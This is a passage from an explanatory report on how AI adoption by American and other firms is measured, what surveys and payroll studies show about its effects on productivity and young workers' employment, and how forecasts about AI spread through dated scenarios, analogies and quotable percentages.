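The surveys' results differ partly because of how they calculate adoption. Suppose a town has ninety firms with 5 employees each, 16% of which use AI, and ten firms with 180 employees each, 36% of which do. Counting every firm equally gives an adoption rate of 18%, while weighting firms by their number of employees gives 32%.

| | Firms | Firms using AI | All employees | Employees at firms using AI |
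|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 90 | 14.4 | 450 | 72 |
| Large firms | 10 | 3.6 | 1,800 | 648 |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 2,250 | 720 |

In this example, 18% of the 100 firms use AI, but those firms employ 32% of the workers (720 of 2,250). The ten large firms are a tenth of all firms but employ four-fifths of the workers, so they have much more weight in the second percentage.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports Census Bureau results showing that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *A.I. Adoption in America* (McElheran, 2024) also found a gap in a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms, where fewer than 6% used any of five AI-related technologies, or just over 18% when weighted by employment.

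A figure weighted by employment counts every worker at a firm that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves. If one bookkeeper at a firm of 180 people uses a chatbot, all 180 count. Allen therefore treats the executives' 78% as an upper bound on the share of people who have access to AI tools at work.

Most of the gap between 18% and 78% must come from the questions and from who answers them. A list of seven technologies helps people remember what they use better than one yes-or-no question does. Executives may know more about their firms than whoever fills in a government form, and, as Allen notes, they may also feel pressure to report that they are using AI. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is that the surveys sample different mixes of firms and people, but weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points. The number of big companies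 in the Atlanta Fed's survey doesn't explain the gap either, because even among firms with at least 250 employees, only about 30% told the Census Bureau in early 2026 that they used AI.

The Census figure is probably too low as a measure of whether anyone at a firm uses AI. The share of workers who use AI for their job can't be higher than the share who work at firms with at least one user, but 41% of workers say they use it, while firms that report using it employ only 32%. Many employees probably use AI without their firm regarding it as something the business does. The two surveys also cover slightly different people, because the Census Bureau leaves out government offices and self-employed people without staff, but this is a less likely explanation for the gap.

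The Census Bureau also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks, and 23% of firms, employing 41% of workers, said yes. Even this would fit the survey of individuals only if every employee at those firms used AI. The share of people working alongside at least one AI user is therefore probably well above 41%, which makes the executives' 54% for language models look reasonable. The Census figure is still the best guide to how many businesses have made AI part of how they operate, and most of the arguments about organisations depend on that.

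### A question that keeps changing

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It wanted to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The wording also excluded many serious uses, because a bakery that used AI for its accounts and advertising could answer no. The Bureau then changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share of firms saying yes rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November. In manufacturing the share more than doubled. These increases came from the new wording rather than a surge in AI use, so the old and new figures do not form a single trend.

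The figures since then cover almost a year and are comparable with one another. Use stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, and then rose faster. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which collects the Bureau's fortnightly results, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Use rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 20 weeks to early April and by 4.8 in the 26 weeks after that. At the average pace of those 46 weeks, half of American firms would be using AI towards the end of 2029, though technologies rarely spread at a steady pace.

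In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence", so the Bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and adds that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, hoped the new language wouldn't confuse anyone, but it may have. IBTimes UK reported in *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* that "Do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share saying yes fell to 24.2%. The Bureau hasn't explained the change in answers, and nobody has shown that the new name caused it. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

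The newest figure is 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

AI use varies widely around that average. Around the start of October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each group of firms with fewer than 50. Firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use it than those with five to nineteen. In May the rate was about 40% in the information industry, which includes software and publishing, and 14% in retail. Within health care, nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. A care home that compares itself with the national average, or even with health care as a whole, may wrongly conclude that it has fallen behind.

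### Picking a number

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart headed "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". It used Census Bureau figures, in which the rate for the largest firms fell from about 14% to 12% over the summer. When Willison updated the chart a year later, the rate was about 40%. Part of that rise came from the wider question, but even under the new wording the rate for large firms rose from about 30% in February to over 40% in October. The 2025 dip was probably noise. The national rate also fell in early 2026, from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks, and was back at 18.9% a month later.

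Other surveys report high figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Bank of America Report* (2026) reports that 84% of owners of small and mid-sized businesses use AI "in some capacity", a phrase that covers almost any use. Goldman Sachs found 86% in a survey of 2,473 people who had been through its own training programme for small businesses, but owners who seek out business training are unlikely to be typical. The choice of question also matters. In the same survey, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites an earlier comparison with a similar gap, in which the Census Bureau found about 9% of firms using AI and the consultancy McKinsey found 72%.

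People who argue about the pace of AI also choose between measures of adoption. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) opens by calling AI's adoption speed "unprecedented" and cites a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees used AI at work. Narayanan prefers the share of working hours spent using AI, which is far lower. Each figure answers a reasonable question, but an account of gradual change that mentions only hours leaves out how widely people have tried AI. Widespread trial is also far from enough to support an account of sudden job loss.

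### What firms expected of themselves

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with what firms reported six months later.

Firms at first overestimated how quickly they would take up AI, then underestimated it, and then predicted it nearly correctly. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. For a short period after that, use grew faster than they had expected. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average error at less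 than 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries.

Highfill and Samuels call this a learning curve, but say they need more years of data to be sure. One reason for doubt is that firms got better at predicting growth only in proportion to where they started, not in percentage points. Their predictions missed by roughly half a percentage point in late 2023 and about a whole point in late 2025. The earlier miss was larger in proportion because only about 4% of firms used AI then, so one extra percentage point would have meant growth of a quarter.

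National totals also hide forecasting errors that cancel out. If one firm plans to use AI but doesn't, and another uses it without having planned to, the total matches the forecast. Finance and professional services, where AI use is high, still underestimated the growth in their own AI use in the latest comparison.

The national forecast may again be too low. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months. By the start of November, 25% were using it.

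Even so, firms' expectations have been a useful early sign of a change in pace. Goldschlag noticed that they began to climb in August 2024, about six months before growth in actual use sped up. In late 2025 no industry expected its rate of use to rise by as much as 10 percentage points in six months. A manager who wants to know whether competitors are about to rush into AI could usefully watch this question, though it covers only the next six months, and the accounts differ most about what happens years from now.

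### How deeply organisations use it

Most firms that use AI use it in only a few parts of the business. The Census Bureau listed 15 business functions, such as marketing, finance and research, and Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, while production and distribution were among the least common. In November 2025, 35% of workers had used generative AI at least once in the previous week, but only 12% had used it daily.

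Bick and colleagues asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those AI helped with. They describe the result as "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six, and AI use was below 70% for every task. Two people doing nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI at all. People who use it for one task tend to take it up for others, so workers may well come to use it for more of their tasks without anyone buying anything new.

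AI companies' records show more precisely how much people use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. Three of its five authors work at OpenAI and the other two were paid contractors. The paper measured use in output tokens, the fragments of words in which a language model writes. Between June 2025 and March 2026, total output rose about sevenfold, and output among organisations that were already customers in June rose about fourfold. If June's output is 1, the total grew by 6 and existing customers supplied 3 of that, or about half the growth.

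The timing does not fit the gradual account well. If each organisation had to learn by slow trial and error, those that started earlier should have deepened their use earlier. Instead, use accelerated in early 2026 among old and new customers alike. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that something affected all of them at once, and better models or new features seem the most likely causes. That suggests improvements in AI can speed up its use inside organisations fairly quickly. But a token count measures how much the AI writes, so a long report adds more to it than a short one even if the short one is more useful.

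Larger companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee. Figures weighted by employment give most weight to these companies, where a smaller share of staff may be using AI, which is another reason not to treat such figures as measures of use. Trainees and others early in their careers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while executives sent fewer, so the executives who answer surveys about AI are not the people who use it most.

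Anthropic's records show a different kind of use, in which companies connect their own software directly to its model Claude instead of having staff type into a chat window. Appel and colleagues classified 77% of this use as automation, meaning that Claude carried out a task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of conversations in the chat app. A high figure is to be expected, because software that calls on an AI has no person in the conversation to help. The 77% is also a share of what these customers did with Claude, not of their work. It therefore doesn't show that businesses mostly use AI to replace people, and it is compatible with the Census Bureau's finding that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks.

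Appel and colleagues also found that complex uses depend on giving the AI the right information, which for some firms would mean expensive changes to how they keep data and organise work. This finding is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say about diffusion, and it comes from the company whose chief executive made the best-known forecast of sudden job loss. The tasks that businesses gave Claude most often tended to be more expensive, which suggests that they cared more about whether AI could do the work than about what it cost.

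AI companies' records can't show how many organisations stay away from AI, because they cover only people who use the products. They are also unreliable evidence of which jobs use it. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and found that the four sources differed considerably on which tasks people use AI for. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell into a category for editing documents, but only 2.4% of workers have occupations that officially include that task. A program that classifies conversations by their text alone can put a lawyer editing a contract and a scientist editing a paper in the same category.

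### Comparisons with the internet

Appel and colleagues report that AI reached in two years the level of use that took the internet about five. The comparison is fair for individuals, since it measures individual use of both technologies. The questions in the survey of workers were also modelled on those the American government had asked about computers since 1984, so differences in wording shouldn't matter much.

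Workers are taking up AI about five times as fast as they took up computers, though employers had to buy the computers first. According to Goldschlag, the share of employed adults who used a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997, or about 2 percentage points a year. The share of workers using generative AI rose by nearly 10 points in the year to November 2025. Gallup found a similar rate of increase over a longer period, from 21% of employees in 2023 to 52% in May 2026, as 24 Chasa reported in *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026).

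Calling AI's uptake "unprecedented" is a bit strong if the comparison includes other technologies people could use on devices they already had. The share of American adults using social media rose from 5% in 2005 to over 40% in 2010, about 7 percentage points a year, which isn't far behind AI.

The starting date can also mislead. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes sense for figures that cover only generative AI, but not for the Census Bureau's 25%, because that figure includes machine learning and voice recognition, which some firms were using years earlier. On that broader definition, the share of firms using AI took about eight years to rise from under 6% to 25%, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed.

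Comparisons with machinery are the least fair. Sixty years after the first industrial robot, 12% of American manufacturing plants had one, but robots are expensive and many plants have no use for them. Figures for electric motors usually measure their share of factory power, so the nearest equivalent for AI is its share of working hours, not the number of people who have tried it. Narayanan and Kapoor should prefer this comparison, but it doesn't entirely support their case. Motors supplied less than 5% of factory power about 15 years after a factory first used one, while generative AI, on Narayanan's figures, accounted for up to 3.5% of working hours within about two years of ChatGPT's release. An hour spent using AI isn't an hour of work done by AI, and the first few per cent are probably the easiest to reach, but even when measured by depth of use, AI's start looks much faster than electricity's.

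## Whether AI has yet changed output and jobs

At the end of 2025, most executives in four rich countries said their firms used AI, and about nine in ten said it had changed neither their staff numbers nor their sales per employee. Economists have since looked for effects in company accounts, payrolls and tax records. They have found little change in output but one worrying change in jobs, among the youngest workers. They disagree about its cause.

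### What executives report

The executives' answers come from *Firm Data on AI*, for which Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. They used four existing panels, three run by central banks and one by Macquarie University. In the American and British panels, staff recruit members by telephone, check their identities and do not pay them. These precautions matter because when an online survey pays people to answer as executives, up to 80% of respondents can be impostors.

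In the survey used by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but more than 90% of all firms reported no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. If every firm that reported a productivity effect used AI, then about one in six AI users reported one. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that AI raised productivity by 0.29% over the three years and did not change employment, counting a "small" effect as 2.5% and a "large" one as 7.5%.

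Such small effects are unsurprising, because the executives themselves use AI for only about 1.5 hours a week on average. If AI made someone a third faster during those hours, it would save them half an hour, or a little over 1% of a 40-hour week. The firm would still have to use that time to increase sales.

The same executives expect AI to have much larger effects over the next three years. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by NBER, the American research body that circulated the paper, compares their forecasts with those of about 3,000 employees. The employees surveyed were all American, so the fair comparison is with American executives.

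| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Executives, United States | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| Employees, United States | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Adding the two columns gives a rough forecast for output. The American forecasts are close, at 1.1% for executives and 1.4% for employees, but the groups disagree about whether firms will produce the extra output with fewer people or more. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their forecast deserves more weight. British executives who expected cuts thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which employees would be slow to notice.

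A fall of 0.7% would mean the loss of about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries, which is serious but far smaller than the losses implied by Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment. The executives were predicting employment only at their own firms, so their answers leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet. Early in 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years, but by the turn of the year they expected a cut of 1.4%.

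### Felt gains and counted gains

A survey of American finance chiefs from the same winter produced larger numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 of them how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. The finance chiefs also estimated how much AI had changed their revenue and their headcount. Subtracting the headcount change from the revenue change gives a gain in output per worker of only 0.6%.

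Baslandze and colleagues call this gap a productivity paradox, after economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They think the most likely explanation is that a better product or a faster decision takes time to bring in money. The finance chiefs expected the gain implied by revenue and headcount to reach 1.8% in 2026, the same gain they felt they had already made in 2025.

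That fits a delay of one year, but both numbers come from the same finance chiefs, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. The companies' actual revenues for 2026 will be a better test than the finance chiefs' impressions.

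Even the lower figure, 0.6% in one year, is about twice what Yotzov and colleagues found over three years. Country doesn't explain the gap, because American executives in their survey reported about the same past gain as the rest. The mix of firms doesn't explain it either, because weighting the finance chiefs' answers to match the American economy leaves the 0.6% unchanged. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the researchers who surveyed the finance chiefs defend asking executives directly, saying that sales and staffing also reflect many other shocks. But each executive must then estimate how much was due to AI rather than those shocks, and the uncertainty in the results is probably about as large as the effects themselves.

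The median firm among those of the finance chiefs expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. In a version of their paper revised in May 2026, Baslandze and colleagues say that most firms mainly buy subscriptions. Additional equipment per worker accounted for only about 15% of the productivity gain, compared with roughly half in the computer boom of the 1990s.

The finance chiefs' answers imply that AI will reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with large companies cutting staff and small ones adding a few. They expect the share of employment in routine clerical work to fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years. Cutting labour costs ranked low among their reasons for investing in AI, well behind making production more efficient, though some may not have wanted to admit that it was a reason.

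### Costs first, gains later

Measured productivity can fall at first even when a technology will eventually raise it. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells $20m worth of goods a year, or $200,000 per employee. Five of them spend a year training colleagues and redesigning how the firm handles orders. Sales fall to $19m, so measured productivity drops by 5%, and the accounts don't record the improvement in how the firm works. The next year the five return to their ordinary jobs and the firm sells $22m, which puts productivity 10% above its original level. Plotted over time, productivity roughly follows the shape of a J.

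*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct search for this J-curve among big companies. The researchers collected every paragraph that mentioned AI in the annual reports of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025, and had a language model score each company from 1 (no use of AI) to 5 (AI deeply integrated into the business). American law forbids materially false statements in these reports, which makes them more reliable than press releases. FedEx scored 4 for 2024, partly because it was testing robots that sort parcels. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5.

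Outside the technology sector, companies that were piloting AI had profit margins about 3 percentage points lower than when they had no AI, while those that had integrated it deeply had margins nearly 13 points higher. This pattern does look like a J, but the evidence for it is weak. The dip is no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues compare companies only with others in the same sector and year, and the estimate for deep integration is based on 19 companies. An average company in the sample keeps about 12% of its revenue as profit, so a true effect of 13 points would mean that AI had doubled profits. More likely, many of these companies were doing well for other reasons. Yu and colleagues say that their results are only correlations, and they found no link between AI and revenue per employee.

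Weak results so far are therefore compatible with both slow and sudden change. Narayanan and Kapoor can expect the dip in the J-curve to be long, while someone who expects sudden job loss can reply that it is about to end. Unless people who invoke the J-curve say when the dip should end, they can use it to explain away any disappointing figure.

To tell these accounts apart, researchers would have to follow firms from the date they reorganised. If the J-curve is real, firms that redesigned their work should do worse than others at first and then overtake them, while firms that only bought subscriptions should show neither the early dip nor the later gain. If AI is less useful than its sellers say, the early reorganisers will never pull ahead.

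The length of the dip would then show which account of pace is more accurate. If firms that reorganised in 2024 are well ahead by 2027, and those that followed in 2025 are well ahead by 2028, the economy could change within a few years. If the gains take a decade to appear, or appear only in software and finance, the gradual account is right. The job-loss account also requires productivity to rise mainly because firms shed staff. Yu and colleagues found no sign of this up to 2025. Companies that had integrated AI deeply employed more people than before, probably because growing companies adopt it sooner.

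### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known evidence of poor results is much weaker than any of these surveys. In July 2025, Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, released *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues. *The GenAI Divide* reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. In August, Fortune turned this into a headline about 95% of company pilots failing. Technology shares fell that week, and some commentators blamed the report.

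The group had interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected questionnaires from 153 senior managers at four industry conferences, and read public accounts of about 300 AI projects. The organisations were not a random sample. Five per cent of 52 is between two and three, so interviewing a couple of other organisations instead could have changed the result a good deal. The report described its figures as only directionally accurate, because they came from interviews rather than company accounts.

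Its definition of success was also demanding. A tool had to get beyond the pilot stage and have a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had mentioned. A pilot therefore counted as a failure if it was still running, or if it saved staff some time but had no visible effect on the accounts.

The 5% also applied only to tools built for a specific task, and it was a share of all the organisations, including those that had never tried one. About 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use. By those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to put one into use. About 40% of organisations had put general chatbots such as ChatGPT into use.

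The headline "95% fail" left all of this out. It was easy to remember, carried MIT's name, and appeared when investors were already worried that AI was a bubble. It suited both people who sell help with AI and people who think AI is useless. Project NANDA also had an interest, since it develops infrastructure for AI agents and the report recommended agents that remember and learn as the remedy.

The much better survey by Yotzov and colleagues supports the underlying idea that most firms can't yet point to a financial gain. But the lack of a measurable effect so far doesn't mean failure, and a firm that abandons a cheap and useful chatbot because of the headline has misread the evidence.

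### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign that AI may already be affecting jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with.

They find no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, against 6% for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

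Comparing the 19% with the earlier headline figures of 13% and 16% makes the gap seem to be growing faster than it is. The earlier figures came from a different calculation, which adjusted for events at each firm. On the present measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 percentage points in a little under a year.

Firms have opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, which matches the early part of the job-loss account. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks outright, and it is absent where they mostly use AI for help. Rival explanations such as higher interest rates do not account for this difference. However, the evidence for it relies on Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude, which are an unreliable guide to who does which job.

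Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap, and three of their own checks give reasons for caution. The first allows for the share of graduates in each occupation, because exposed occupations employ more graduates and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. This halves the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. It may overcorrect, since AI could be replacing the book knowledge that graduates bring.

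Some of the movement also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home, and then fell back. But by November 2022 they had only returned to their pre-pandemic position, and young workers in them have since lost about another 17 points, so a return to normal does not explain the later loss.

The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey, a gap that could be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The finding is therefore fairly solid for young people seeking office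 jobs at banks or consultancies, but weak for young Americans as a whole.

### Chatbot users in Denmark

Denmark allows a more direct test because its statistics office can survey people about AI and then look up their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, invited 115,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 from 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round, in late 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release.

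Chatbot users earned 4–9% more than non-users, but this gap predated ChatGPT. By December 2024 chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. (FlowingData (2025) reported that the 2025 version of the study ruled out effects above 1%.) The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, said they saved more than an hour a day, or had started in the first year. If the gains follow a J-curve, they had not yet appeared for early adopters after two years.

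In the survey, 85% of users reported spending the time they saved on other tasks, some of which exist only because of AI. Teachers, for example, now have to work out which homework a chatbot wrote. About a third of the new AI-related work consisted of checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules.

Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the pay of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers. People often change jobs for a raise, though, so chatbots can't account for all of the difference.

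An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* and presented its findings as a challenge to "narratives of imminent disruption". The new title puts more emphasis on how work is changing while wages hold steady. The main result on wages and hours is the same in both versions, so someone who reads only the titles might think the evidence had changed more than it has.

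### Why the two studies differ

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Place and end date | United States, June 2026 | Denmark, December 2024 |
| People | Employees of ADP's clients | Workers in 11 exposed occupations |
| Comparison | More exposed occupations against less exposed ones | Users and adopting workplaces against others in the same occupation |
| Main outcome | Number of people employed, by age | Earnings, hours and employment |
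| Main result | Young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind | No average effect above 2% |

Much of the apparent conflict between the headline results arises because they measure different things. People who already have jobs can keep their pay and hours while firms hire fewer newcomers. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations. But they could also see which employers had adopted chatbots, and those employers had not cut young staff any more than the others had.

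This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline, at least up to the end of 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't run the same test because ADP withholds its clients' names. Instead, they compare American states and find that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell most where people use Claude most. Those states also have a different mix of industries, so this is only weak evidence that AI caused the decline.

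The Danish comparison cannot, however, detect anything that affects every employer in an occupation equally. If all accountancy firms hired fewer trainees because they expected AI to do trainees' work soon, firms that hadn't bought a chatbot would cut back as much as firms that had, and the comparison would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. They doubt that these effects are large, because the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all Danish hours and earnings. But young workers are a small part of that total, so a fall in trainee hiring could easily go unnoticed.

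The American comparison has the opposite weakness. It captures effects that spread across a whole occupation, but mixes them with the effects of everything else that happened to exposed occupations after 2022, including remote work and changes in schooling.

The Danish data also end 18 months earlier, before firms made much use of agents that can finish a piece of work on their own. This can't fully explain why the results differ, since ADP's records already showed a large gap by 2024. But it makes the Danish result poor evidence about the effects of today's AI.

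The studies together indicate that employers in Denmark and the United States probably became less willing to hire young people for jobs exposed to AI. Before 2025, the employers' own use of chatbots was probably not the main reason. Expectations about AI could be a reason, and so could unrelated causes. Danish data extended to the end of 2026 would clarify the cause more than another year of American payroll data would.

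### From 0.07 to 3.4 percentage points a year

Estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy differ even more than the studies of jobs do. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, predicts that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, which would make the economy about 0.7% more productive by the end of that period. The consultancy McKinsey wrote in 2023 that automation could add up to 3.4 points a year, or about 40% over a decade.

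Acemoglu gets his figure by multiplying three numbers, and each is open to dispute. He estimates that AI could help with about 20% of work, measured by its cost. He then assumes that using AI will be worthwhile for 23% of that within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early chatbots suggested that AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task, or about 14% of its total cost. So the gain is

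0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over ten years, the figure that Yotzov and colleagues cite. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a lot.

| Share of work AI can help with | Share of that worth doing in ten years | Saving in total cost | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 100% | 14% | 0.3 points |
| 40% | 100% | 28% | 1.1 points |

The last row is close to the top of the range that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel obtained from a framework much like Acemoglu's. Baslandze and colleagues report that range as 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, so people who accept the same formula can disagree by a factor of about 18.

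Acemoglu's inputs now look low. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay to build its own system, but anyone can rent a language model for a few dollars. The 27% came from studies of chatbots that helped people write and answer customers, long before AI could complete two in five freelance projects. However, a minority of the chatbot users in the Danish study had taken on new tasks because of AI, including checking its output, and experiments on single tasks can miss that extra work.

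McKinsey's figure of 3.4 points a year covers every kind of automation, including robots and older software, and is the top of a range that starts at 0.5. The figure depends on very fast adoption and on everyone whose work is automated moving to other work at which they are at least as productive. It also measures output per worker, which rises when firms buy more equipment, an effect that Acemoglu's figure excludes. McKinsey's estimate for generative AI alone was 0.1 to 0.6 points a year. Comparing Acemoglu's 0.07 with that range is fairer and removes most of the gap.

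The remaining disagreement is mainly about adoption. Acemoglu expects that by the mid-2030s firms will find AI worth using for only a small part of the work it could help with, while McKinsey's higher figures depend on firms using it widely by then. Adoption is also the main dispute between the gradual account and its critics. Neither estimate allows for AI that speeds up research itself, so someone who believes *AI 2027* would reject both.

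American executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.3% over three years, or about 0.75 percentage points a year. That is more than ten times Acemoglu's figure and slightly above McKinsey's range for generative AI. However, executives who have just bought a technology may be too hopeful about it.

AI may have begun to affect national productivity statistics. Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in experiments weren't yet visible in figures for the whole economy. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the American data, he said he now saw signs of them. The timing is consistent with an effect from AI, but productivity also changes for many other reasons, and the gains that executives had reported by then were probably too small to account for much of the revision.

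## How the accounts are made and spread

Few people have read the calculations behind Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year or McKinsey's 3.4. Most, including most managers, hear about AI's future through essays, interviews and headlines. The people who produce these rely on a few devices: dated scenarios, historical analogies, insider testimony and single quotable percentages.

### Four devices

A dated scenario such as *AI 2027* has to set out what happens first, what it causes and when, so readers can look for the weakest step and compare the early ones with events. But detail also makes a story feel more likely when it should do the opposite. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the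 chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations that year. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break in relations alone.

If a scenario has ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the story has a 35% chance of coming true as written. The ending may be more likely than that, because other routes could lead to it, but a single scenario doesn't show how many there are.

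A historical analogy supplies a mechanism and a rough timetable, as the electric motor does for Narayanan and Kapoor, but the writer chooses which analogy to use. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* uses the lamplighter, whose trade vanished and whose job nobody now wants. Matt Shumer, whose company sells an AI writing assistant, chose February 2020, when few people took Covid seriously, for his essay *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Most readers remember how quickly that changed, but they are less likely to remember the warnings in the 2000s of a bird flu pandemic that did not happen. Covid also spread without anyone deciding to adopt it, so the comparison leaves out adoption, the stage at which the gradual account expects most of the delay.

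Insiders can describe things that outsiders can't see. Shumer writes that he tells an AI what app he wants, leaves for four hours and comes back to finished work better than his own. Readers can't check what the work was or how often it went wrong. The experience he describes is in programming, but he extends his conclusions to law, finance and medicine, partly because the managing partner of a law firm told him that AI was like having a team of associates.

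Percentages spread furthest because they fit in a headline, but they tend to lose their conditions when repeated. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI *could* eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Nine months later, Shumer told his readers that Amodei had predicted it *would*. Frey and Osborne's 47% and the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail lost their caveats in much the same way. Still, a number with a date can be proved wrong, unlike a vague phrase such as "massive disruption".

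The field's vocabulary can mislead too. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) coined the word "glosslighting" for using an everyday word in a narrow technical sense. The audience hears the everyday meaning, and the speaker can retreat to the technical one if challenged. "Alignment" suggests that an AI shares human values, but in practice it often means that the AI scores well against a model of people's preferences. An influential paper on getting language models to write out intermediate steps left open whether the models were really reasoning, yet it has "elicits reasoning" in its title. LaCroix and colleagues don't accuse researchers of trying to deceive. Their complaint is also more about words than about what AI can do. An AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be equally impressive whether or not people called the process reasoning.

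### How expectations change what people do

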